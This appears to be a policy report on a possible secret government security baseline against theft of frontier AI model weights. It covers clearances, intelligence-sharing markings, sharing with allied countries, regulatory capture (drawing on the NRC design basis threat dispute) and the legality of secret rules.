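The big labs already have some ties to classified work. In June 2025, Anthropic announced models for agencies that do such work, and earlier that year OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. More such work may follow, since Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) describes contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as a lifeline for AI companies whose market values might fall. Each contract could provide a sponsor, but an employee cleared to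 help a customer use a model doesn't automatically have a need to know about spies trying to steal the model's weights.

Labs have also been hiring more counterintelligence staff. Anthropic hired 33 in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of these jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000. According to Constantin's summary of a November *Financial Times* report, some of OpenAI's recruits came from the CIA, and Anthropic has put former intelligence staff in "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

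OpenAI has also advertised for a senior investigator with a US government clearance, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The company may have classified security work for this person, or it may simply trust the government's background checks. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds the supply. A baseline that forced every lab to hire cleared staff at once would make the shortage worse, and the government might lose more of its own experts.

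### Hiring, openness and equal treatment

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a 2023 CSET estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many of them have become US citizens and some always were, so citizenship rules exclude fewer than 70% from clearances. But non-citizens can get only limited access to classified information, and only in exceptional cases, so a lab's best expert on server security might not be allowed to read a classified description of the attacker.

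If labs gave the most important security jobs to cleared people, other staff could lose promotions for reasons unrelated to their ability. The law limits this practice, because employers generally may not favor citizens over workers such as permanent residents and refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. A lab could therefore reserve a post for citizens if the work required a clearance, but not merely as a precaution.

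California law makes private vetting harder as well. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate a job candidate, the candidate may be entitled to a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shown to the candidate. Just Security suggests the government could do the sensitive checks under NSPM-11 and give the lab only a recommendation. That would protect the intelligence, but a rejected candidate might never learn the reason and would have little chance to correct a mistake.

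Labs have become less open even without clearances. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building that other staff can't enter, according to the *Financial Times*. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can see after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room. A few cleared people in the security department would add little to these restrictions.

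A clearance requirement for research would be a much bigger change. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 6 December 2026 that the NSA was considering one for sensitive AI work on cryptography. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposal would become a formal rule. If it did, some labs would need cleared researchers as well as cleared guards, and opponents of a secret baseline could reasonably ask what other research the requirement might extend to.

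### Whether the costs are modest

There appears to be no public estimate of what a cleared security program would cost a frontier lab. The government pays for the background investigations of contractors' staff, so the lab's main expenses would be salaries, the secure room and time. If these came to $4 million in the first year (an invented figure), they would equal 0.04% of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion a year and 10% of the budget of a startup that spends $40 million. RAND warned that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms. Shared secure rooms and the Homeland Security program would reduce the burden, and a baseline could also exempt companies whose models nobody would spend much to steal.

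The financial costs are probably modest for the largest labs, as some people argue. At the salaries Ma reports, Anthropic's 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026 would cost roughly $7 million to $17 million a year, before shares and bonuses. Many contractors far smaller than OpenAI already have facility clearances. Just Security also argues for matching the checks to the job, with only basic screening for most employees and rigorous vetting for the few who could move raw model weights. The article is about access to models rather than to intelligence, but a cleared program could work the same way, with clearances for perhaps twenty people and no change for the rest.

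The labs might still get little in return. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided. A lab could spend a year getting its staff and room approved and then receive one vague briefing. Before starting, it would be sensible to ask the sponsoring agency which documents the lab's staff could read, how often the agency would update them, and who would review the instructions for the lab's engineers.

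## Sharing with labs that have foreign staff, owners and sites

Citizenship would also limit which documents a lab's staff could read. Releasability rules, which are separate from clearances, set which countries may see a piece of intelligence, and they are mostly written for foreign readers who work for foreign governments. Frontier labs hire from all over the world, so a lab's security chief might be allowed to read a threat description that is off limits to the person running the servers.

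### What the markings allow

US intelligence agencies mark reports to show who outside the country may have them. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* defines the main markings:

| Marking | Who may have the intelligence |
|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreign government or other foreign body, unless the agency that produced it agrees first |
| REL TO, followed by a list | The listed countries, which may keep a copy |
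| DISPLAY ONLY, followed by a list | The listed countries, which may look but not keep a copy |
| RELIDO | Nobody yet, because the agency has left the decision to a disclosure official |

Each paragraph can have its own marking, but the whole document takes the most restrictive one. A single NOFORN paragraph therefore prevents a forty-page threat description from being shared with any ally until someone moves that paragraph to an annex.

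An agency can also mark a report ORCON ("Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator"; Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). Readers then need the agency's permission to forward the report or copy parts of it into another document. Drawing on thirty such reports for a baseline would require permission for each one.

Unclassified information can have similar limits. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* includes a marking that restricts information to named countries. According to DoD's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*, some unclassified material can be marked NOFORN, and green card holders may not read it, though some dual citizens with US citizenship may. If officials issued a baseline below the classified level, as the NRC does for nuclear plants, they would also have to leave these markings off for foreign engineers to read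 it.

### Who decides, and who else must agree

ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a directive that FAS dates to March 2013, allows only government officials to decide to release intelligence abroad. They must find that the release would benefit the United States and that the recipient would probably protect the information. Agencies should normally answer routine requests within seven working days and explain any refusal in writing.

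The directive doesn't generally treat private foreign citizens and contractors as "foreign entities" that can receive intelligence, though the Director of National Intelligence can make exceptions. Intelligence would therefore normally reach a lab's London office through the British government.

Governments usually sign a security agreement before exchanging classified material. Each promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own and to limit who else receives them. The agreement doesn't oblige either government to share anything. The eCFR doesn't list these agreements because some countries keep theirs confidential. As DCSA's *International Transfers* explains, the material must travel through channels that both governments approve, with an official on each side, so a cleared employee in San Francisco can't send a classified threat description directly to a cleared colleague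 in London.

Allies also control the release of intelligence they have given the United States. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* forbids passing an ally's intelligence to another country without the ally's consent. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to allies, defines protected foreign information to also include material produced under confidential joint arrangements. If one paragraph of a baseline draws on reports from four allies, and each independently agrees to release 90% of the time, all four would agree only about 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>).

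Another of ODNI's criteria could cause problems for labs with sites abroad. Agencies generally may not give a country intelligence about itself unless that country helped produce it or agreed to its collection. Exceptions need approval from the Director of National Intelligence. If US agencies learned that a foreign service had infiltrated a Norwegian maintenance company, they might need that approval to tell Norway, the government best placed to act.

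### One lab and three versions of the threat

A hypothetical lab has its headquarters in San Francisco, a research office in London and data centers in Virginia, Australia and Norway. The US government has written a description, classified Secret, of the attackers the lab must stop. The government could limit the description to US citizens, release it to the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely), or issue a tearline, an unclassified version rewritten to hide the sources.

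| Reader | US citizens only | Five Eyes | Unclassified tearline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared American in San Francisco | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British engineer in San Francisco | No | Not through the lab's US clearance | Yes |
| Cleared American in London | Usually only on US government premises | Usually only on US government premises | Yes |
| British security manager in London, cleared by Britain | No | Yes, if the British government supplies it | Yes |
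| Indian researcher in London | No | No | Yes |
| Cleared Australian manager at the Australian site | No | Yes, if the Australian government supplies it | Yes |
| Norwegian technician at the Norwegian site | No | No | Yes |

Non-citizens can occasionally get limited access to classified information, but that access never covers intelligence, according to eCFR. The United States could therefore give the document to the British government, but could not use a San Francisco lab's clearance to give it to a British engineer who works there.

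The file for the cleared American in London would normally stay at an embassy or another US government site, because US contractors may not store classified files at a foreign subsidiary. The subsidiary can hold a copy only if the US government has first transferred it to the British government.

The Five Eyes version may therefore add fewer readers than it seems to. Suppose 100 engineers protect the lab's weights, with 45 from the US, 15 from the other four countries and 40 from elsewhere. If ten of the 15 work in San Francisco, the Five Eyes version adds at most five readers. Those five still need clearances from their own governments.

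Even an unclassified tearline can be shared with the lab's whole team only if it has no restrictive marking. The lab would also have to check its contract, because cleared contractors may not give non-public government information to foreign citizens unless the contract allows it.

Foreign owners have no more right to read the description than foreign staff do. A Japanese director couldn't see a document restricted to the Five Eyes countries, even if the government's ownership review had cleared the company.

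### How foreign the real labs are

Google DeepMind would have the most trouble with a baseline limited to US citizens. Its parent company, Alphabet, is American, but DeepMind is based in London and employs about 2,000 people in Britain. OpenAI had only about 30 researchers in London in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reports that the company plans to make London its largest research hub outside the United States, with responsibility for "key components" of its frontier models. OpenAI's European headquarters is in Dublin, and even a baseline open to citizens of all Five Eyes countries would exclude Irish staff there.

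Anthropic has taken London office space for 800 people, roughly four times its staff there at the time, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London*. These figures don't show how many people in London can access model weights, which matters more for a baseline than the size of the office.

Some data centers are also outside the Five Eyes. In May 2025, OpenAI announced one in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and other partners. A copy of a model's weights stored there would need at least as much protection as one in Virginia, but most of the local staff wouldn't be allowed to read a classified description of the threat.

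The June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline showed how hard it is to divide a lab's work by citizenship. It barred access only for foreign citizens, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but the company had to shut the models off for everyone to comply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Restricting a document would disrupt a lab much less than restricting its products, but it could still prevent some members of an engineering team from reading what their colleagues can.

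### Allied channels

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It could use its own sources to brief a lab's cleared staff in London without waiting for American intelligence. But British rules would then control who else could read the briefing. If the British government refused permission to share it, staff at the lab's American headquarters could know less about the threat than their colleagues in London.

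Britain's AI Security Institute mainly studies what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Anthropic says the institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, as did the US government. The institute therefore has a working relationship with the lab, but finding ways around a model's safeguards is different from working out how a spy would steal its weights.

In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share more information on AI security, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. They also plan to develop compatible standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This could eventually let each country accept a lab's compliance with the other's standard, but the announcement sets no requirements for labs.

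The Five Eyes have been more specific in public. In April 2024 their cyber agencies published guidance on deploying AI systems, which engineers of any nationality can read. In it, they told organizations to isolate the storage of model weights, for example in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network. The agencies' joint statement from June, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), is more urgent but broader. In it, they warn leaders that AI will transform cyber threats within months. The five countries' security ministers also met in Sydney in August to discuss AI threats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime* (2026).

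In April 2026, OpenAI briefed Five Eyes members on GPT-5.4-Cyber, its new model for cyber defense, and worked on getting governments vetted to use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. The briefings gave governments information about a product rather than giving OpenAI threat intelligence. At a separate event for US officials, OpenAI's head of national security policy said she hoped to build channels for sharing threat intelligence. The briefings show that a lab can reach all five governments quickly, which would help if it found an intruder in its London office.

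The US government also has orders to share more with allies. Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 makes the Secretary of State responsible for a strategy to share findings, "as appropriate", on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. The strategy could fit that description without mentioning spies at American labs. Horizon notes that the strategy is the State Department's only formal task in the memorandum. The White House set no deadline for it, and no public version appears to have come out by early December.

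### Three ways to write an allied baseline

A thief will target whichever site is easiest, which is the best reason for the allies to write a single baseline at a classification level that everyone protecting the weights can read. The lab could then defend its London and Virginia sites against the same attacker, and its engineers could discuss the problem with each other regardless of nationality.

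Getting five governments to agree on the text would be difficult. Each could remove anything that might expose its sources, and the result might be too vague to be useful. It would help if allied officials worked together on the full intelligence before writing the version for labs. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) recommends dropping the NOFORN restriction for Five Eyes representatives inside US intelligence agencies. This could produce a better shared baseline, though it wouldn't let a British engineer at a lab read the intelligence behind it.

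National baselines would avoid these negotiations. Each government could use its best sources without asking other governments, enforce the rules on its own territory and update them as soon as it learned something new. Britain also has reason not to depend on Washington. Four days after the June order, Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, asked whether the country was ready to lose access to the latest technology.

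National baselines could contradict each other. Suppose the United States required that only American citizens administer servers holding a lab's weights, while Britain required that only people with British clearances administer those in Britain. The lab could look for Americans whom Britain would clear, or keep its weights out of Britain. If both rules were secret, the lab might not be allowed to tell either government about the conflict.

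The third option is a public core with secret national additions. The core would describe the attackers in enough detail for engineers to plan against them, much as RAND's public levels do. Governments could give cleared staff the few details that must stay secret. Most of the security work would need only the core, so the lab's Indian researcher and Norwegian technician could take part in it.

The European Union has a published starting point for such a core. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Developers choose any attackers beyond that minimum, so the code is much weaker than a government-written threat description.

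Secret additions could still leave gaps between sites. If the United States told the lab to defend against a new way of copying weights, but the lab could make the change only in Virginia, a thief could use that method in Norway. The government would need to approve a version of the instruction for every site, or the lab would have to remove the weights from sites that couldn't receive it. If either condition is met, a public core looks like the best fit for a multinational lab, because most engineers' work would depend least on their citizenship.

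### Labs outside the alliance

A Five Eyes baseline would leave out Mistral, the French developer, even though France is a NATO ally. The United States could release a threat description to France separately, but it would need to check whether the release could include the other four countries' intelligence. Mistral could use a public core immediately. French officials could then add their own intelligence, or ask Washington for a particular detail instead of the whole document.

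Chinese labs are a harder case because they compete with American labs and their government is the one US officials worry about most. The US government would be very unlikely to give them intelligence about the Chinese government's methods, but they could read a public core of the baseline and use it to protect their own models from theft. They could also study it for clues about how American labs defend themselves, which is a reason to keep the details of each lab's defenses out of the published text.

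## Industry influence on a baseline outsiders cannot see

Firms must be able to read a secret baseline to meet it, and officials usually ask for their comments before making it final. Critics without clearances can't read it at any stage. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a rule comes to serve the firms it binds instead of its stated purpose. The best-documented dispute over this risk is about the NRC's revision of its design basis threat after September 11, 2001.

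### What the industry objected to

The NRC's threat analysts were still assessing the intelligence when they circulated their draft in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the plants' trade group, sent written objections. GAO later compared these with what the analysts recommended in April and what the commissioners approved:

| Part of the draft | NEI's objection | What the analysts did | What the commissioners did |
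|---|---|---|---|
| Truck bomb | A bomb that big was unlikely, police would probably spot it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Cut it to the size NEI proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
| Weapons | Some were too expensive to defend against, or typical of an enemy of the United States | Dropped several | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | Better vetting had made one less likely, and the industry knew of no cost-effective defense | Kept the insider | Kept the insider, but added that vetting could make one less likely |

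NEI estimated that defending against one weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million, plus up to $2 million a year. Another weapon would have made the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete. For defending against the insider, NEI estimated $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for extra staff. Across all 65 sites, the staff alone would have cost $325 million a year. By comparison, NEI put the cost of all the industry's security improvements from September 2001 to June 2004 at $1.2 billion.

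The analysts justified the smaller truck bomb partly by saying that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in their draft. But they also said the larger bomb would not be reasonable or practical to include, which is a judgment about plants rather than terrorists. They dropped several weapons because terrorists had rarely used them in armed assaults, yet recommended some of them for the separate design basis threat that covers sites holding bomb-grade material. The NRC justifies the difference by saying that thieves need greater capabilities than saboteurs because thieves have to get out again. That might justify assuming a larger force of thieves, but it is a weak reason to assume that saboteurs would not use an available weapon.

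The analysts gave way on some points but kept the insider and one weapon that terrorists around the world had used since the 1970s. The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other. At the same time, they told the staff to study what it would cost to defend against one of the two, so they removed it before they knew the full cost.

### What GAO could show

The analysts made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence hadn't changed. This was GAO's best evidence of industry influence, but GAO found only an appearance of influence and a possibility that the industry had swayed how the analysts read the intelligence. It did not conclude that the industry had caused the changes.

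The head of the threat staff replied that none of the changes rested solely on the industry's views, and other officials credited further analysis. Both accounts could be true, since an objection can prompt an analyst to reread a report and reach a different conclusion. Comparing the January and April drafts can't settle the question, because federal agencies, state governments and senior NRC staff also had a chance to influence the draft in those months.

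GAO later recorded all three of its recommendations as implemented:

- It had asked the NRC to have a different office collect the industry's comments. The NRC decided that its threat analysts would give senior managers an initial assessment before seeking any comments, and that another branch of the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response would evaluate the comments first.
- It had asked for explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to defend against. As evidence that the NRC had done this, GAO cited the 2007 rule's narrower exemption for enemies of the United States.
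- It had asked for further improvements to the mock attacks. The NRC issued instructions in 2006 for the people who referee them.

The entry on criteria is hard to reconcile with the rule that GAO cited, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007). The commissioners wrote there that detailed criteria would be "unduly restrictive". This wasn't quite a refusal, because GAO had explained that it wanted general criteria rather than detailed ones. But the rule still leaves the commissioners to decide case by case what is reasonable.

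The separation between analysts and industry may not have lasted. The NRC has since eliminated the office that contained both branches, according to Edwin Lyman. The public record of the current revision begins with NEI's letter of October 2025, whereas GAO's remedy depended on the analysts making the first proposal and the industry responding to it.

### The watchdog's charge

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, went further than GAO. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, given to a House subcommittee in April 2006, the group's executive director called the NRC a "captured regulator" that had weakened the rule on weapons, truck bombs and insiders because the industry thought a stronger one would cost too much. She noted that the industry had been able to lobby first the analysts and then the commissioners.

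Brian's evidence is strongest on weapons. POGO believed that the commissioners had removed rocket-propelled grenades and .50-caliber rifles firing armor-piercing rounds. GAO's public report doesn't name the weapons, but the rifle would fit NEI's complaint about shielding. She also pointed to a relatively cheap defense against the grenades, a screen that sets them off before they reach the wall.

NEI replied that the plants' containment buildings already protected reactors from grenades. In *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, a University of Texas study, Kirkham and Kuperman (2013) point out that attackers could use grenades to get into the plant and then do damage in other ways. They add that if plants could already cope with the weapon, the NRC would have had no reason to remove it.

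According to GAO, the analysts reduced the size of the truck bomb and the commissioners accepted their figure, although Brian blamed the commissioners for the reduction. If the industry influenced that decision, it did so at the analysts' stage, when the assessment was supposed to be based only on intelligence.

The charge of industry influence is weakest on insiders, because the analysts and commissioners kept the violent insider in the rule despite the industry's objections and cost estimates. But the tests may have been weaker than the rule. Kirkham and Kuperman cite critics who say the mock attacks might not include an insider who takes part in the violence. An industry official answered that the mock attackers do get inside information, but this covers only an insider who passes on secrets.

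### Whether guards can do an army's work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main defense is that it sets the design basis threat at the largest adversary a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. In 2007, it noted that plant guards could generally carry only weapons available to civilians, and that it had no power to put federal troops or guards at the plants. It also thought federal guards would confuse the chain of command in an emergency.

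POGO had already replied, in a 2006 letter to the NRC's chairman, that private guards also protect the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, where they must be ready for a much stronger attack. So private employment alone doesn't limit what guards can do, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the department's guards carry automatic weapons. But Congress gave the NRC power in 2005 to let plant guards carry heavier weapons, so the legal limit was partly within the NRC's control.

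The NRC's argument is much stronger for some threats than for others. Shooting down an airliner takes missiles and military authority, and no one seriously wants a utility to have either. But a plant needs no such weapons or authority to put up a screen against grenades or thicker shielding against rifles.

Relying on the government to stop an attacker also works only if it can arrive in time. POGO's experts expected an attack on a plant to be over in 3 to 10 minutes, while a police assault team would need 90 minutes to two hours to arrive ready to fight. Brian wanted officials to determine the threat first, then have the government cover whatever private guards couldn't, at the industry's expense. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary between the plant's duties and the government's was neither possible nor desirable.

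By law, the NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. It said it had not done so in the 2007 rule, but added that the relative costs of different ways to meet a requirement might affect its non-public guidance. Choosing a cheaper defense is different from assuming a weaker attacker, but the public can't check which the NRC has done, because the guidance also contains the list of weapons the attacker is assumed to have. GAO found that some commissioners had considered cost in 2003.

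### When the state pays

Brian thought the Energy Department had a tougher standard because no industry was lobbying it. She said the department planned for three times as many attackers as the NRC did. She was comparing sites that hold nuclear weapons or their ingredients with power plants, so some of the gap may reflect the greater harm a stolen bomb could do. But the department's rules against sabotage were also stricter than the NRC's, and the risk of a stolen bomb doesn't explain that difference.

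But the department also faced cost pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) reports that some department officials called the design basis threat the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford. The department's own analysis found that budget and political pressures appeared to have significantly influenced the number of attackers in earlier versions.

In the 2003 version, only sites and operations that handled complete nuclear weapons had to prepare for a force near the low end of the intelligence agencies' estimate. Other sites with large amounts of bomb-grade material had to plan for about as many attackers as in the early 1980s. Department officials said the intelligence estimate covered the worst case worldwide over ten years, while they were planning for the next five years in the United States, where terrorists would have more trouble operating.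 But the estimate no longer distinguished between attacks at home and abroad.

According to POGO, the number of attackers the Energy Department's sites had to plan for peaked at 19 in 2004, fell to 15 because of the cost, and was 10 to 12 by 2013. POGO put the NRC's number at five. These figures are unofficial, but if they are right, the gap between the two agencies narrowed with no private utilities involved. The contractors who run the department's sites commented on drafts, but the government pays for their security. Apparently, whoever pays for security, whether a company or the government, prefers to plan for fewer attackers.

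A tougher standard also doesn't help until sites meet it. POGO reported that fewer than half of eleven nuclear weapons sites would have enough security by the department's 2008 deadline.

Kirkham and Kuperman compared the NRC with the Energy and Defense Departments and concluded that every site where an attack could be catastrophic should have to protect against the same design basis threat. They argued that the government doesn't know which sites terrorists prefer or which attack would cause the most harm, so it has no sound basis for letting some sites prepare for a weaker attacker. They said the government should supply any protection a private plant couldn't afford.

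The argument for equal treatment goes too far. Officials can be unsure how sites rank and still have good reason to think that a stolen bomb would be worse than a damaged reactor. But the study's approach to paying for security would help even if the standards varied. If a plant's operator could say it couldn't afford the required security without changing the official description of the attacker, the description would be more accurate, and everyone who could read it would know how much protection was missing.

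### Whether secrecy makes capture easier

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because each firm has a lot at stake while a bad rule harms each member of the public too little to be worth fighting. Opponents of a secret baseline say secrecy makes this imbalance worse, because the few outsiders who would have fought a bad rule anyway cannot see it.

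In 2003, secrecy kept watchdog groups from commenting on the draft. The plants and NEI commented, but so did other federal agencies and states with nuclear plants. A governor has good reason to want a plant well defended, although the state may also depend on the plant for jobs and taxes.

Outsiders could comment when the NRC turned the orders into a public rule. The NRC received 919 comments, including some from 13 citizens' groups. About 820 supported a single idea, a ring of steel beams and cables to stop aircraft, which the NRC rejected. People focused on aircraft because they knew the rule left aircraft out, but they couldn't tell whether the truck bomb in the rule was too small. Public comments were still of some use. The final rule explicitly named cyberattacks, as one commenter had urged, though Congress had also told the NRC to consider them.

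Secrecy also weakens critics after a rule is final. According to Physics Today's *Are US reactors vulnerable to terrorists?* (2013), NEI dismissed the Texas study as the work of a graduate research assistant who lacked the confidential information needed to assess the plants' security. She couldn't have obtained that information, so NEI could have made the same objection to any outsider. An NRC official also disputed the study's claim that plants didn't have to guard against attacks from the water. Outsiders could check that claim against the public rule, which includes a bomb on a boat, but they had no way to check the number of attackers.

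The biggest loss in a closed process may be rival cost estimates. NEI said defending against one weapon would cost up to $7 million per site, while Brian thought a cheap screen would stop rocket-propelled grenades. In an open process, a screen manufacturer could have submitted a price, and the two sides could at least have checked whether they meant the same weapon.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that GAO's auditors, who had clearances, did find the problem. They read the drafts, the industry's letter and the commissioners' votes, and published enough for POGO to build a case. The reply is strong, but GAO began its work because a subcommittee chairman asked, and it published its findings almost three years after the orders, when the plants had already built their new defenses. Energy Department officials also refused for a year to show GAO the draft threat descriptions.

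An industry can capture its regulator even when the rules are public. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled US airline fares and routes, largely through public proceedings, and never let a new company join the major national airlines. But economists could compare the board's fares with the much lower fares of airlines it didn't control, which flew only within California or Texas. That evidence helped persuade Congress to end the controls. Secrecy probably affects how long capture lasts more than whether it happens, because outsiders can't measure how much a secret rule harms them.

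### Telling capture from useful advice

Firms often know facts that officials need when writing rules. A plant with a public road 50 meters from its reactor building can't keep trucks 100 meters away (the distances are invented), and a regulator who ignores the road will write a rule that the plant can't obey.

One useful sign of industry influence is what officials change in response to industry's advice. Advice about feasibility should affect the deadline, the choice of defense or who pays, but not the assumed attacker. In 2003, one NRC commissioner proposed doing this by keeping the larger truck bomb as the assumed threat and exempting sites without enough land. The exemptions would have shown the NRC which plants were exposed. The majority instead accepted the analysts' smaller bomb for every plant, including those with plenty of room.

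It also matters whether anyone else takes over the defense. If officials decide that private guards can't stop a certain attack and then station police nearby, they have probably acted in good faith. If they remove the attack from the threat description and arrange nothing else, the firm saves money while the public takes on the risk, perhaps without knowing it.

Another sign of industry influence is that the mistakes all favor the firms. An unbiased process should sometimes reveal that a defense costs less than expected, and lead to a tighter rule. The NRC could look for such cases because it had approved an option that let plants volunteer for a harder mock attack after easily beating two others. If many plants had passed the harder one, the official attacker was probably too weak. Few plants passing would not prove that the official attacker was strong enough, since plants build their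 defenses around the attacker they are told to expect.

By these standards, the 2003 record is mixed. The decision on the truck bomb looks most like capture, because the analysts adopted the industry's figure and gave practicality as a reason, while the decision on the insider looks least like it. The decision on the two weapons is harder to judge, because the commissioners had a legitimate role in deciding what plants should handle but gave no joint reason for their choice.

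### How this would work with AI labs

Perhaps half a dozen companies train frontier models, so officials could discuss a secret baseline with all of them in one meeting. If officials invited only the largest labs, as the White House did with its testing framework, smaller labs might not learn what was in the baseline until they had to comply.

Labs also compete much more directly than most nuclear plants do, which could make capture harder. Suppose one lab says that cutting its training servers off from the internet would delay its next model by six months. A rival that has already done it in six weeks could tell officials so. But the rival would also have a reason to ask for rules that only it could meet, so a strict baseline could still be captured, and officials who looked only for weak rules would miss it.

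They would also have trouble checking the six-month estimate, because most of the people who know how to run such servers work for the labs. Cleared engineers at cloud companies, chip makers or the national laboratories could provide a second opinion, though cloud companies that sell computing power to the labs would be less independent than they seem. It might be better to pay one lab to try the measure on a small cluster while government engineers watch.

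The labs have been hiring from the intelligence agencies, and the movement of staff in both directions could help or hurt. A former NSA analyst at a lab might explain to its engineers what a state attacker is like. But a current analyst who hopes for a job at a lab paying two or three times as much might hesitate to describe an attacker the lab can't afford to stop.

Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific contract or case they played a substantial part in. The ban usually doesn't cover work on general rules, so an analyst could help write the baseline, join a lab, and return to argue for changes. Senior officials must generally wait a year before lobbying their old agency. The government could set a longer ban for everyone who worked on the baseline's description of the attacker, although that might discourage the best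 candidates from taking the job.

The Pentagon is also one of the labs' customers, and the NSA, an obvious choice to write the threat description, is part of the same department. If a stricter baseline delayed a model by three months or raised its price, the Pentagon would have to wait longer or pay more. It would also suffer if China stole a model it relied on, so it would have a reason to want strong security too. But the Energy Department had at least as much reason to protect its nuclear weapons, and its officials still adjusted their description of the threat to fit the budget.

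One protection would be to have people who neither buy models nor depend on them describe the attacker. Another would be to have a separate office review the description and put any disagreement in writing. The Energy Department had an office like this. The department had set a lower standard for sites where terrorists might set off a makeshift nuclear bomb than for sites with finished weapons, and the office's officials argued that both should face the same requirements. GAO learned of their objection and reported it to Congress.

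## Whether secret requirements can lawfully bind private firms

A lab that thought its rivals had shaped a secret baseline in their own favor could sue the government, but it probably wouldn't win just by showing that the baseline was secret. American courts have repeatedly let the government enforce requirements that the public can't read, provided that Congress gave it the power and that it told those who had to comply what to do. The government would find the first condition harder to meet for AI labs, because no statute clearly lets an agency tell a private developer how well to guard its model weights.

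### What a court would ask

Five legal tests matter most:

- Statutory authority: an agency can impose only the duties that Congress has allowed it to impose. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges interpret these statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.
- Notice and comment: an agency must normally publish a draft rule, take comments and answer the significant ones. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions and government contracts, and lets an agency skip the process for "good cause", such as an emergency.
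- Publication: general rules must appear in the *Federal Register*. An agency can't hold an unpublished rule against someone who didn't have actual and timely notice of its terms. Properly classified material is exempt from the duty to publish.
- Fair notice: an agency can't punish a firm for breaking a requirement that the firm had no way to understand. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of a rule on toxic chemicals but threw out General Electric's $25,000 fine, because the company couldn't have known that the agency read it that way.
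- Due process: before the government takes away property or a legal right, it must normally explain why and let the owner respond. Courts weigh what the firm could lose, how likely a mistake is and whether better procedures would prevent it, and the government's own interests.

Which test matters most depends on what the government keeps secret:

| Arrangement | Example | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
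| A public rule with secret details | The NRC's design basis threat | Should the public have had a chance to comment on the details? |
| A secret order shown to the firm | Early cybersecurity directives for pipelines | Did Congress allow the agency to skip the usual process? |
| A public order based on secret evidence | An order to sell a wind farm near a Navy range | Did the firm get a fair chance to reply? |
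| An order the firm may not mention | Britain's notices to technology companies | Can the government silence the firm? |

### A public rule with secret details

In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the NRC's 2007 rule, which gave a general description of the attacker in public and put the numbers in restricted guidance. The consumer group Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace had argued that the commission acted arbitrarily by leaving out attacks from the air. The court accepted that the commission could rely on other federal agencies to prevent such attacks and on the plants to limit the damage. It didn't have to decide whether the secret number of attackers was too low.

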